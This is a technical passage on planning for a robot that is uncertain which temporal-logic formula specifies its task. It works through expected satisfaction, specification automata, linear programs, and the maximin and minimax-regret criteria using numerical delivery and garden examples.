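Maximizing expected satisfaction is less convincing when the robot repeats the task. Over 100 deliveries, bad luck on the road tends to even out, but uncertainty about the rule does not, because the same rule applies every time. Unless someone corrects the robot, plan B has an 80% chance of producing about 95 satisfactory deliveries and a 20% chance of producing none. Plan C produces about 70 in either case. The averages are 76 for plan B and 70 for plan C, but many users would accept the lower average to avoid a 20% chance of complete failure.

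*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a paper about robots that are unsure of their reward function, makes the general point that maximizing expected reward is equivalent to planning with the mean of the possible rewards, so the spread around the mean has no effect. It proposes planning for the worst case among a sample of possible rewards instead.

### Goals that no one can rank

Adding up the b_i p_i also assumes that satisfying one rule is comparable to satisfying another. This is reasonable when the candidates are rival guesses about what one person meant, because only one of them is correct and the sum is the probability of satisfying it. It is less reasonable when the formulas are separate goals that a person values differently, because the weights must then express importance instead of probability.

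If a user can rank the goals, a planner can turn the ranking into numbers. In *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023) let the user write "this if possible, otherwise that", and their planner minimizes an expected dissatisfaction score. With three options in order of preference, the scores are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and failing at all three scores 1. Because the steps are equal, a coin toss between the best and worst options has the same expected score as getting the middle option for certain, whether or not the user considers them equally good.

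Sometimes there is no complete ranking. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, give two reasons: a robot may have to act before it knows all of the user's preferences, and some outcomes lack a common basis for comparison. Their example is a robot bee that pollinates a garden on a limited battery. There are four possible outcomes:

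- p1: it pollinates the tulips and then at least one other kind of flower.
- p2: it pollinates two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids.
- p3: it pollinates only the tulips.
- p4: it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

The owner likes p1 best and p4 least but has not ranked p2 and p3 against each other. These preferences form a partial order, in which unranked options are not necessarily equally good.

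Rahmani and colleagues compare policies using stochastic dominance. In the version they call weak, one policy dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to produce that outcome or a better one, and for some outcome it is more likely to. Suppose policies X, Y and Z all achieve p1 half the time. In the other half, X yields p2, Y yields p3 and Z yields p4. X and Y both dominate Z, but neither dominates the other, because X is more likely to yield "p2 or better" and Y is more likely to yield "p3 or better".

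Which policy dominates can depend on the definition of dominance. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) compares three versions, and one of its numerical examples also applies to the garden. Policy V yields p2, p3 and p4 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Policy W yields p1, p2 and p4 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Both have a 0.5 chance of "p2 or better" and a 0.3 chance of "p3 or better". Under weak dominance, W dominates because only W can achieve p1. Weak* dominance replaces the test for p1 with a test for anything better than p4, and V dominates because it has a 0.8 chance of passing, compared with 0.5 for W. Strong dominance includes both tests, so neither policy dominates.

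To find policies that no other policy dominates, the planner treats each test as a separate objective, such as maximizing the probability of "p2 or better", and maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives. Rahmani and colleagues tried 1,000 random sets of weights, and none of the resulting policies dominated another, but the policies differed greatly. With weights of 0.466 on p1, 0.412 on "p2 or better" and 0.122 on "p3 or better", the bee achieved p2 in 69% of runs and p3 in 18%. With weights of 0.428, 0.223 and 0.349, it achieved p2 in 1% and p3 in 74%.

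Equal weights also favor one outcome over another, and which one depends on how reliably the bee moves. They led to p3 in 70% of runs when the bee always moved in the direction it chose, but to p2 in 82% when its moves succeeded only 70% of the time. Partial orders let a planner discard clearly inferior policies without ranking p2 against p3, but someone still has to choose among the remaining policies.

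Later work looks for simpler comparisons and ways to learn the order. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, give each outcome a rank. Outcomes that no other outcome beats get rank 0, those unbeaten among the remaining outcomes get rank 1, and so on. In the garden, p1 has rank 0, p2 and p3 have rank 1, and p4 has rank 2. The ranks discard some information, but they are enough to compute strategies with the best guaranteed outcome against an opponent. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses how to infer the order from people's choices between pairs of behaviors.

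## Turning the belief into one planning problem

Expected satisfaction scores a finished trace, but the robot has to choose its actions one at a time, and the right action can depend on something that happened much earlier. For example, whether handing over the parcel at the office door satisfies or violates φ2 depends on whether the robot scanned it earlier, and the robot's location doesn't show that. Standard methods for solving MDPs require a reward that depends only on the current state. Shah and colleagues therefore add to the state a record of what must still happen or be avoided to satisfy each candidate formula, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP.

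### Formula progression

The record comes from formula progression. After each step, the program takes a formula and the truth values it has just observed, and rewrites the formula into what must hold from the next step on. A trace satisfies the old formula now exactly when the rest of the trace satisfies the new one. For simple propositions p and q, the rules are:

- F p becomes "true" if p holds now, and otherwise stays as it is.
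- G p stays as it is if p holds now, and otherwise becomes "false".
- p U q becomes "true" if q holds now, stays as it is if only p holds, and becomes "false" if neither does.
- In a conjunction, each part progresses separately.

In the delivery example, φ2 is F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan). When the robot scans the parcel, the second part becomes true and only F deliver remains. A delivery then makes the whole formula true. If the robot delivers first, the second part becomes false and stays false whatever the robot does later. The current version of the formula therefore contains everything the robot needs to remember about its past.

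### The specification automaton

Shah and colleagues work through a belief with two candidates. Both require the robot to reach a place W2 and never enter a place T0, but one also requires it to visit W1 first:

- Strict candidate, probability 0.3: G ¬T0 ∧ F W2 ∧ (¬W2 U W1)
- Loose candidate, probability 0.7: G ¬T0 ∧ F W2

Progression turns each formula into a small automaton whose states are the formulas that rewriting can produce. The strict candidate has four states: the original formula, G ¬T0 ∧ F W2 (after a visit to W1), G ¬T0 (after W1 and then W2) and "false". The loose candidate has three states: the original formula, G ¬T0 and "false".

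The specification automaton tracks both candidates together, so each of its states is a pair of formulas. Pairing every state of one automaton with every state of the other gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, but most of them can never occur. To find those that can, the program runs a breadth-first search. It starts from the two original formulas, progresses both under every possible combination of truth values, adds any new pairs to a list, and repeats the process for each pair on the list until nothing new appears. Only five pairs turn up:

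| What has happened | Strict candidate still requires | Loose candidate still requires | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant yet | Everything | Everything | None |
| Visited W1 | Reach W2, avoid T0 | Reach W2, avoid T0 | None |
| Visited W1, then W2 | Avoid T0 | Avoid T0 | 1.0 |
| Visited W2 without W1 | Violated | Avoid T0 | 0.4 |
| Entered T0 | Violated | Violated | −1.0 |

No pair has the strict candidate satisfied and the loose one violated, because every trace that satisfies the strict candidate also satisfies the loose one.

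The last three states are terminal, and only they carry a reward. Under expected satisfaction, reaching W2 without W1 earns a reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Other criteria use the same automaton with different rewards. The most-likely criterion would assign a reward of 1 for reaching W2 with or without W1, so the robot would have no reason to visit W1. Coverage would assign the three terminal states rewards of 2, 0 and −2.

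### Adding the environment

The automaton describes only the task, so the final step is to combine it with the environment's MDP, which models the world the robot acts in. Each state of the combined problem, called the product, consists of a physical state x and an automaton state. When the robot takes an action, the world moves to a new state x′ with the probability given by the MDP. The labeling function then gives the propositions that are true in x′, and every formula progresses based on them. Progression is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the world.

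In the product, the best policy for expected satisfaction needs no memory beyond the automaton state. In Xuan and Wang's example, the agent had to remember whether it had reached y before going to x, and an automaton for the two goals records this.

The drawback is that the planning problem can become large. As in the table-setting task, the number of product states can be as high as the number of physical states multiplied by the number of automaton states.

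### Which formulas qualify

Shah and colleagues restrict the candidates to formulas with a safe part and a co-safe part joined by "and". The robot then receives the reward when its trace satisfies the co-safe part or violates the formula. G F kitchen would never trigger a reward, because progression never reduces it to true or false, whatever the robot does.

A terminal state can still contain an active prohibition, because the compilation counts a candidate as satisfied once only its safe part is left. In the example above, the robot earns its full reward on reaching W2, even though it could enter T0 a minute later. This is harmless if the run ends there, as a delivery run does, or if the robot can stay where it is. If the robot keeps working, another controller has to enforce the prohibition.

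If the office closes before the robot delivers the parcel, the automaton has not reached a terminal state. The planner then has to assign a reward of −1 at closing time, instead of the 0 that Shah and colleagues use, for the reward to match expected satisfaction.

### Why the automaton usually stays manageable

Exponential growth is only the worst case. Twenty-five formulas with three states each would have 3^25 combinations, or about 847 billion, but the automaton for the 25 table-setting candidates has only 3,025 states.

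Shah and colleagues attribute such savings to logical correlation between the candidates. The effect is easiest to see in terms of clauses. Since each part of a conjunction progresses separately, the automaton's state depends only on the status of the distinct clauses, however many candidates share them. The delivery example has three:

- The delivery is pending or done.
- The scanning rule is pending, satisfied or violated.
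- The ban on corridor c is intact or violated.

That allows at most 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, compared with 24 for the three separate automata. Breadth-first search reaches eight of them, four before the delivery and four after it. The terminal rewards are 1.0 for a scanned parcel that avoided the corridor, 0.6 for a scanned parcel that went through it, 0.4 for an unscanned parcel that avoided it, and 0 for an unscanned parcel that went through it. A fourth candidate that required both precautions would change the rewards without adding a state.

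The saving disappears when each candidate adds a clause that can change independently of the others. If ten candidates each require a visit to a different place, there are 2^10 = 1,024 states, all reachable because the robot can visit any subset of the places.

### Learning from moves the robot did not make

A robot that doesn't know the transition probabilities can learn by trial and error. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. When the robot moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm replaces Q(s, a) with

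(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′)),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, α is a learning rate and γ is a discount factor below 1 that shrinks later rewards.

In the product, this would mean learning about every place once for each automaton state. Counterfactual updates avoid much of the repetition. Suppose the robot goes straight to W2 without visiting W1 and receives 0.4. The program can calculate that the same move would have earned 1.0 if the robot had already visited W1, and it updates that estimate too. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes the general method, which generates one experience for each automaton state after every action, and shows that Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy. The extra experiences can also go into the stored data that deep learning methods train on. In the table-setting task, Shah and colleagues' agent learned faster with these updates,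 and its performance varied less between training runs.

The method works because the automaton has no influence on the physical world. As *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) explains, an observed move is therefore a valid sample for every automaton state. For this to hold in the delivery example, the model's physical state must include the time of day, because scanning delays the robot's departure. Without it, the model would treat a robot that had scanned the parcel as having as much time left as one that had not.

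The discount factor penalizes slow precautions. Shah and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their small examples. At that rate, a reward of 1.0 that arrives 18 steps later is worth 0.95^18 ≈ 0.397, slightly less than an immediate 0.4. If visiting W1 first took 18 extra steps, the robot would skip it, even though the visit raises expected satisfaction from 0.7 to 1. This problem does not arise in their examples because every place is one action away.

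### The polytope of satisfaction vectors

A single reward is enough for expected satisfaction, the most-likely criterion and coverage. Criteria that depend on the worst entry of the satisfaction vector require a description of every vector that some policy can achieve.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives a minimal example with two goals and three actions. The first action achieves the goals with probabilities (0.6, 0), the second with (0, 0.8) and the third with (0.5, 0.5). An agent that picks among the actions at random can achieve any weighted average of these three pairs, so the achievable pairs fill a triangle. If the two goals were rival candidate formulas, the third action would have the highest expected satisfaction whenever the first candidate had a probability between 0.375 and about 0.83. Outside that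 range, one of the other two actions would score higher.

The same holds for larger problems. In a finite product whose runs end, the achievable satisfaction vectors form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Deterministic policies achieve the corners, and randomized policies achieve the points in between. If plans A to D were the only deterministic policies in the delivery example, the polytope would be a tetrahedron with one plan's vector at each corner.

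Each decision criterion selects a point in this solid. Points with the same expected satisfaction, 0.5 p_1 + 0.3 p_2 + 0.2 p_3, lie on a flat sheet. Pushing the sheet outward raises the score, and the last point it touches is plan B. Coverage uses equal weights, which tilt the sheet so that it last touches plan C. The most-likely criterion puts all the weight on p_1, so the sheet last touches plan A. A flat sheet always touches at least one corner last, so these criteria never need a randomized policy. Maximin and minimax regret may need one, because their best point may lie on an edge or a face.

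The Pareto front consists of the achievable vectors for which no other policy does better on one candidate without doing worse on another. Listing all of its corners can be impractical even with two objectives. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states whose fronts have at least n^(c log n) corners, for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial. They also show that a planner can approximate the front to any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

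### The linear program

A planner can search the polytope without listing its corners by solving a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The main variables are y(s, a), the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in product state s. For a terminal state t, y(t) is the probability that the run ends there. Write μ(s) for the probability that the run starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) for the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′. The program is:

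- **Maximize** Σ b_i p_i
- **Flow through each non-terminal state s:** Σ_a y(s, a) = μ(s) + Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′)
- **Flow into each terminal state t:** y(t) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(t | s′, a′) y(s′, a′)
- **Satisfaction of each candidate:** p_i = the sum of y(t) over the terminal states t in which φi holds
- **No negative flow:** all y ≥ 0

The first flow constraint requires the robot to leave each state as often as it starts in it or enters it. The planner normalizes a solution to get a policy. In state s, the robot takes action a with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y(s, a′) over all actions a′.

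A simplified delivery example has two decisions, whether to scan and which route to take. Let y_A, y_B, y_C and y_D be the probabilities of ending up with each plan, and let y_scan and y_skip be the probabilities of scanning and not scanning. The flow constraints are

y_scan + y_skip = 1, y_B + y_C = y_scan, y_A + y_D = y_skip.

The satisfaction probabilities follow from the table of plans. For instance, p_2 = 0.95 y_B + 0.70 y_C. The objective works out as

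0.50 y_A + 0.76 y_B + 0.70 y_C + 0.56 y_D,

which is highest when y_scan = y_B = 1. A coin toss between plans A and D corresponds to y_skip = 1 and y_A = y_D = 0.5. After skipping the scan, the robot would choose each route half the time.

Any MDP solver can maximize expected satisfaction alone, since it is a single reward. The advantage of the linear program is that we can handle later criteria by adding constraints to it, such as a lower bound on every p_i for maximin or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

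The program assumes that the expected counts are finite, which is true of a delivery run because the office closes. For problems without a deadline, Etessami and colleagues first remove states from which the agent can no longer reach any target. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses a discounted version of the same flow constraints for a robot with a belief over reward functions, and the discount keeps the counts finite.

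The approach also extends to formulas like G F kitchen. Etessami and colleagues identify states from which the agent can satisfy a given set of formulas with probability 1, and add an action there that commits the agent to satisfying them. Each of these actions leads to a new terminal state. With these additions, the linear program applies as before. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the size of the formulas.

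### What current solvers can handle

In *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) present MOPMC, a solver that handles several objectives at once and can run on a graphics processor. They compared it with Storm and PRISM, two established tools for checking probabilistic models. Each tool had 1,000 seconds to determine whether some policy meets a given threshold on every objective.

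| Test | MOPMC | Storm | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, 1.92 million states | 16 s | 21 s | 96 s |
| 908,000 states, 10 objectives | 13 s | Timed out | Timed out |
| Specialized model, 100 objectives | 2 s | Timed out | 50 s |

The second test is the most informative for planning with a belief because it combines a large product with a fair number of objectives. Storm had already timed out at 10 objectives on the specialized model.

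MOPMC can also pick a point in the polytope by minimizing a convex function, such as the squared distance from a target. In a driving example, no policy could meet all four targets at once, one of which was a probability of at most 0.169 of leaving the lane. At the closest achievable point, that probability was 0.172, and reaching the point required a random mixture of four controller settings. With 100 objectives, this kind of query took 26 seconds and used all 200 iterations that the tool allows, so the answer may not have been exactly optimal.

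A planner can handle larger products if it gives up probabilities. Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Property Synthesis*, treat the environment as an opponent and compute which sets of goals an agent can guarantee. Their method adds one true-or-false variable per goal and handles all the sets in a single computation. With 17 goals and about 101 million product states, it took 1,003 seconds, while checking the sets one by one took 2,813. But a guarantee is a demanding standard. In the delivery example, φ1 is the only candidate that any plan satisfies with certainty, and every precaution carries some risk of a late delivery, so the method would recommend plan A. Weinhuber and colleagues leave weighted goals and MDPs to future work.

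When a product is too large to store, a program can sample policies instead. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) represents each policy by a 32-bit number. A hash function combines that number with the current state to select an action, so the program doesn't need to store a table of states. It simulates many policies to estimate the Pareto front from below, with a stated level of confidence. This produced useful estimates for problems that were too large for Storm. However, the program may never sample the best policies, so no finite number of samples can rule out a better trade-off.

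## Guarding against the worst case: maximin and minimax regret

A planner that knows which satisfaction vectors are achievable can also choose among them without using the belief. Two criteria do this, and both judge a policy by the candidate under which it does worst:

- Maximin: choose the policy that maximizes min_i p_i, its lowest satisfaction probability.
- Minimax regret: choose the policy that minimizes max_i (V_i − p_i), its largest regret.

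Here V_i is the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy φi, written p_i* earlier. Neither formula uses the probabilities b_i, and listing a candidate twice has no effect. In the delivery example, V_1 is 1.00 (plan A), V_2 is 0.95 (plan B) and V_3 is 0.80 (plan D).

| Plan | Lowest satisfaction | Regret, φ1 | Regret, φ2 | Regret, φ3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
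| B | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| D | 0 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

Both criteria select plan C, so the robot scans the parcel and takes the long way. Compared with plan B, its breach falls from 0.2 to 0 and its completion from 0.95 to 0.70.

### Candidates that no policy can satisfy

The two criteria can give different results when a candidate is very hard to satisfy. Suppose a translator adds φ4, which requires the robot to deliver the parcel by a goods lift that no longer exists. Every policy satisfies φ4 with probability 0, so its lowest satisfaction is also 0, and maximin now ranks plans A and C equally. Regret under φ4 is 0 for every policy because V_4 is 0, so minimax regret still selects plan C.

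Maximin does even worse when a candidate is barely possible to satisfy. Suppose the lift exists but works on only 5% of runs, and a new plan E scans the parcel and waits for the lift. Plan E satisfies each of the four candidates with probability 0.05, while plans A to D never satisfy φ4. Maximin now selects plan E, which fails 95% of the time whichever rule is true. Plan C's regret under φ4 is only 0.05, so its largest regret remains 0.30 and minimax regret still selects it.

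### Origins

The statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of decisions on limiting the worst outcome. Leonard Savage proposed measuring that outcome by regret. Manski (2019) recalls in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, called maximin "ultrapessimistic" because it can lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. If he replaces it, he loses 1 unit. If he uses it, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Under maximin he replaces the ladder even if tests suggest that it is sound, because an imperfect test leaves some risk of the larger loss. His regret is 9 if he uses a defective ladder and 2 if he discards a sound one. If he follows a free test that is right 90% of the time in either case,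 his largest average regret is 0.9. Without the test he could not get it below about 1.6, so under minimax regret the test is worth using.

Savage preferred the word "loss" to "regret," which he found too emotional. He never fully endorsed the minimax regret criterion, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he counted minimax rules among the ill-founded methods of statistics.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to an agent whose user can give only upper and lower bounds on the rewards. They favor it over maximin because it penalizes a policy under a given reward function only if another policy would do better under that function. If the chosen policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward function is true.

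### The linear program for a list of formulas

With a finite list of candidates, a planner can compute minimax regret in two stages. It first finds each V_i by solving an ordinary planning problem for φi alone. It then solves the linear program from the previous section with a new objective and one new constraint for each candidate:

- **Minimize** z
- **Regret limits:** V_i − p_i ≤ z for every i
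- **Flow and satisfaction constraints:** as before

The variable z is an upper bound on all the regrets, so minimizing it makes it equal to the largest one. For maximin, the planner instead maximizes a variable t, subject to p_i ≥ t for every i.

The solution may be randomized. In the delivery example, plan C remains the best choice under maximin, but a lottery over plans has a lower maximum regret than any single plan. The lottery selects plan B with probability 0.21, C with 0.73 and D with 0.06. Its satisfaction vector is about (0.76, 0.71, 0.56), so its regret is 0.24 under all three candidates. To carry it out, the robot scans the parcel with probability 15/16. It then takes corridor c with probability 0.22 if it has scanned, and otherwise always takes the long way.

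Step-by-step methods such as dynamic programming do not fit this problem well. The true formula stays the same for the whole run, but as Regan and Boutilier explain, working stage by stage would allow the worst case to be a different reward function at each stage. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows that such methods can overstate the largest regret and produce overly cautious policies. Its method reduces the error by keeping the worst case fixed for several steps at a time, which takes more computation. The linear program avoids the error because each of its constraints refers to one candidate over the whole run.

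### When the possible rewards form a continuous set

Regan and Boutilier face a harder problem, because bounds on rewards allow infinitely many reward functions. Regret is always largest at a corner of the set of allowed functions, so only the corners matter, but there can be too many to list. With ten states and five actions there are 50 rewards to bound, and if the bounds are independent, the set has 2^50 corners, or about 10^15.

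Their method, constraint generation, therefore adds constraints only as it needs them:

1. A linear program finds the policy with the smallest largest regret over the few reward functions collected so far.
2. An integer program searches the whole set for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret.
3. If this regret is higher than the linear program's value, the method adds a constraint for the new reward function and repeats. Otherwise the policy is optimal.

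The integer program takes most of the time because it has a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, and Regan and Boutilier could solve only small problems exactly. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that the continuous problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. A list of formulas avoids this particular difficulty because the planner knows every corner in advance.

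Regret also helps an agent decide what to ask. Regan and Boutilier simulated users who answered questions of the form "is this reward at least b?" On the problems with 50 unknown rewards, their method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point, about 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, measured by the total width of the bounds. The method had not asked about rewards that could not affect the choice of policy.

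### Is a lottery acceptable for one delivery?

The lottery lowers the largest regret from plan C's 0.30 to 0.24. Compared with plan C, it raises the chance of success by about 6 percentage points under φ1 and 1 point under φ2, but lowers it by 14 points under φ3. It also brings back violations, with a breach of about 0.06 under the original belief, mostly because the robot enters corridor c in 21% of runs.

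The figure of 0.24 applies before the draw. If the draw selects plan B and φ3 is true, the robot is certain to break the rule. Plan C also carries risk, since the parcel arrives late in 30% of runs, but those delays come from conditions on the route. With the lottery, the robot enters a corridor that may be forbidden because of a random number, which is hard to justify to the person who forbade it.

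Someone who trusts their probability distribution over the candidate formulas never needs a lottery, since randomizing cannot raise expected satisfaction. Savage finds lotteries more natural when people disagree, as when two walkers toss a coin to decide which branch of a road to take. By the same reasoning, a lottery is more suitable when the candidates express different people's wishes than when they are rival guesses about what one person meant.

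Rigter and colleagues say that hedging against several possibilities generally requires randomization. They also recommend minimax regret for areas such as medicine, where regulators examine a policy before anyone uses it. A regulator would probably approve plan C more readily than the lottery, and in this example requiring a fixed plan raises the largest regret by only 0.06.

### Why the problem can still be NP-hard

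Fixed plans can be difficult to compute. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite list of possible MDPs and deterministic, memoryless policies, in which the current state alone determines the action. The paper gives a method that can prepare several policies in advance, but it proves that minimizing the maximum regret is NP-hard even for a single policy.

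The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the question is whether one assignment of truth values satisfies them all. The agent passes through one state per variable and chooses "true" or "false" in each. Each clause has its own MDP, in which the agent moves to a winning state as soon as one of its choices satisfies that clause. Any single clause can be satisfied, so the best value in every MDP is 1. A policy with zero regret must therefore satisfy every clause, so finding one solves the 3-SAT instance.

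This seems to conflict with the linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, but part of the explanation is that the two problems differ. The linear program allows randomized policies and assumes a single set of transition probabilities, so the same flows determine every p_i. In Lutz and colleagues' problem, the transitions differ between MDPs, so one policy produces different flows in each. Requiring a deterministic policy would also turn the linear program into an integer program, because all the flow from each state would have to go through one action.

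The size of the product explains the rest. One can restate the 3-SAT construction with a single MDP and one candidate formula per clause, each requiring at least one of three choices. Randomizing doesn't help, because a lottery has zero regret only if every plan it might select satisfies all the candidates. The linear program still applies, and it runs in time polynomial in the size of the product. But the product can be exponentially large, because the specification automaton has to record which clauses the agent has satisfied so far, which can take 2^m states for m clauses.

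In practice, exact search can handle moderate cases. With a five-minute limit, the algorithm of Lutz and colleagues proved its single policy optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, while an earlier integer program did so on 3.

### Plans that affect the choice without being chosen

Plan A has zero probability in the lottery, but removing it from the available plans still changes the result. The best value for φ1 drops from 1.00 to 0.95, which lowers every other plan's regret under φ1. The best lottery then includes plan B with probability 0.16 and plan C with probability 0.84, and no longer includes plan D.

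The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this dependence on which other policies are available a serious flaw in minimax regret. Savage compares it to a customer switching from chicken to duck after learning that the butcher also sells geese. Maximin does not have this problem because it scores each policy using only that policy's satisfaction vector.

Savage answers that minimax regret is a rule of thumb and that nobody claims it identifies the best act. Manski adds that the inconsistency does not by itself harm the decision maker, since when the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option does at least as well in every case. A robot's engineers still have to decide which plans count as available, because including a shortcut that the robot would never take can change its behavior.

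### The belief behind the worst case

Although maximin ignores the belief, its value equals the best expected satisfaction under the least favorable belief. This follows from a theorem by Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*. They study an agent that can see its state but doesn't know which of several environments it is in, each with its own transition probabilities. The worst-case value is the highest probability of success the agent can guarantee in every environment. The prior value is the highest average probability of success when the environment is drawn from a known distribution, called the prior. By the theorem, the worst-case value equals the lowest prior value over all priors.

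In one of their examples, a deck contains two copies of one card and one copy of another, and a player sees one draw before guessing which card is duplicated. Guessing the drawn card succeeds with probability 2/3 for either deck, and no strategy guarantees more. A player who considers one deck three times as likely as the other can raise the probability of success to 3/4 by always guessing that deck. If both decks are equally likely, the best possible result is again 2/3.

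The simple half of the proof shows that no prior value can be lower than the worst-case value, because a policy's average over the environments is at least its result in the worst one. For the other half, Bordais and Raskin use von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies if the agent may choose its strategy by lottery at the start. They then show that a single strategy that randomizes as it goes produces the same probabilities as the lottery in every environment.

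If the task ends, one can encode a hidden formula as a hidden environment. Each candidate formula φi gets its own environment i, and all the environments have the same transitions until the end of the run. A final step in environment i then leads to a state "win" if the trace satisfies φi and to a state "lose" otherwise. The probability of winning in environment i is therefore p_i, the worst-case value is the maximin value, and the prior value is the best expected satisfaction. The environments differ only after the last decision, so the robot cannot learn which one it is in while it still has choices to make. The task has to end because a prohibition such as G ¬c cannot be confirmed as satisfied while the run continues.

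In the delivery example, the best expected satisfaction is 0.76 under the original belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Under the belief (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) it is 0.70, achieved by plan C. Plan C scores 0.70 under every belief, so the best expected satisfaction is never lower than 0.70, which is the maximin value.

The minimax theorem also applies to regret. Under a belief of about (0.61, 0.13, 0.26), plans B, C and D all have an average regret of 0.24, and plan A has a higher one. A robot that uses the minimax-regret lottery therefore acts as if φ3 had a probability of about 0.26, whatever its actual probability is.

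### Should one improbable rule decide?

This can lead to unreasonable choices. Suppose φ3 has a probability of only 0.001, and φ1 and φ2 share the rest. Plan B satisfies the true formula with probability 0.949 and plan C with probability 0.70, yet both criteria still select C from the four plans. The robot gives up about 25 percentage points of success probability to guard against a formula that is almost certainly not the true one. Savage makes the same point with an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that cars with internal combustion engines would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, one would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, even though betting against obsolescence was plainly sound.

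The usual defense is that the probabilities may be wrong. Savage imagines telling a critic that his own probability judgments are vague, whereas the limit on his regret is certain. He finds this persuasive when the limit is small compared with the possible losses from other choices. Manski observes that statisticians have long struggled to say where prior probabilities should come from, and concludes that decision makers often have none they can credibly defend. A robot that takes instructions can have equally doubtful probabilities, such as the unchecked ones from Fushimi and colleagues' parser.

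But a belief with small errors is still worth using. We can measure the distance between two beliefs as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Bordais and Raskin show that the prior value changes by no more than this distance. The same is true of each policy's average, so a robot that plans with the wrong belief loses at most twice the distance. If the distance is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.10, well below the 0.25 lost by choosing plan C when φ3 is very improbable. The case for minimax regret is therefore strongest when the probabilities could be badly wrong and a mistake would have serious consequences.

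The user can also trust the belief only in part. Manski mentions minimizing the largest average regret over all the probability distributions that a decision maker considers credible. Suppose the user trusts only the order of the candidates, with φ1 at least as probable as φ2, and φ2 at least as probable as φ3. Plan B's largest average regret is then 0.28, when all three candidates are equally probable, and Plan C's is 0.30, when φ1 is certain. Trusting only the order therefore narrowly changes the choice among the four plans from C back to B.

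## Satisfying every formula in a high-probability set

Maximin and minimax regret can let a formula with a probability of 0.001 decide the plan. A robot can avoid this by using the belief only to discard the least probable candidates, then planning to satisfy all the rest. The high-probability set S contains the most probable candidates, added in order until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, for a δ chosen by the user. The robot plans to satisfy the conjunction of the formulas in S. With δ = 0, the set contains every candidate.

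The conjunction is a single formula, so existing planners can handle it. For the three delivery candidates, it is F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan) ∧ G ¬c. Its automaton has four states, while the specification automaton has eight, because the planner doesn't have to record which candidates a failed run still satisfies.

### The guarantee

Suppose a policy satisfies the conjunction with probability q. Any trace that satisfies the conjunction satisfies every member of S, so p_i ≥ q for each member. The probability that the robot satisfies the true formula is then

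Σ b_i p_i (all candidates) ≥ Σ b_i p_i (members of S) ≥ q × Σ b_i (members of S) ≥ (1 − δ) q.

The first step does not count any success under candidates outside S. The calculation also assumes that the random outcomes of the robot's run are independent of which formula is true. Without that assumption, the guarantee drops to q − δ, because in the worst case the failed runs and the cases where S omits the true formula never overlap.

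In the delivery example, the choice of δ determines the plan:

| δ | Members of S | Total probability | Best plan | q | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | φ1, φ2, φ3 | 1.0 | C | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 to just below 0.5 | φ1, φ2 | 0.8 | B | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 or more | φ1 | 0.5 | A | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last column uses the actual total probability of S, which can be higher than 1 − δ.

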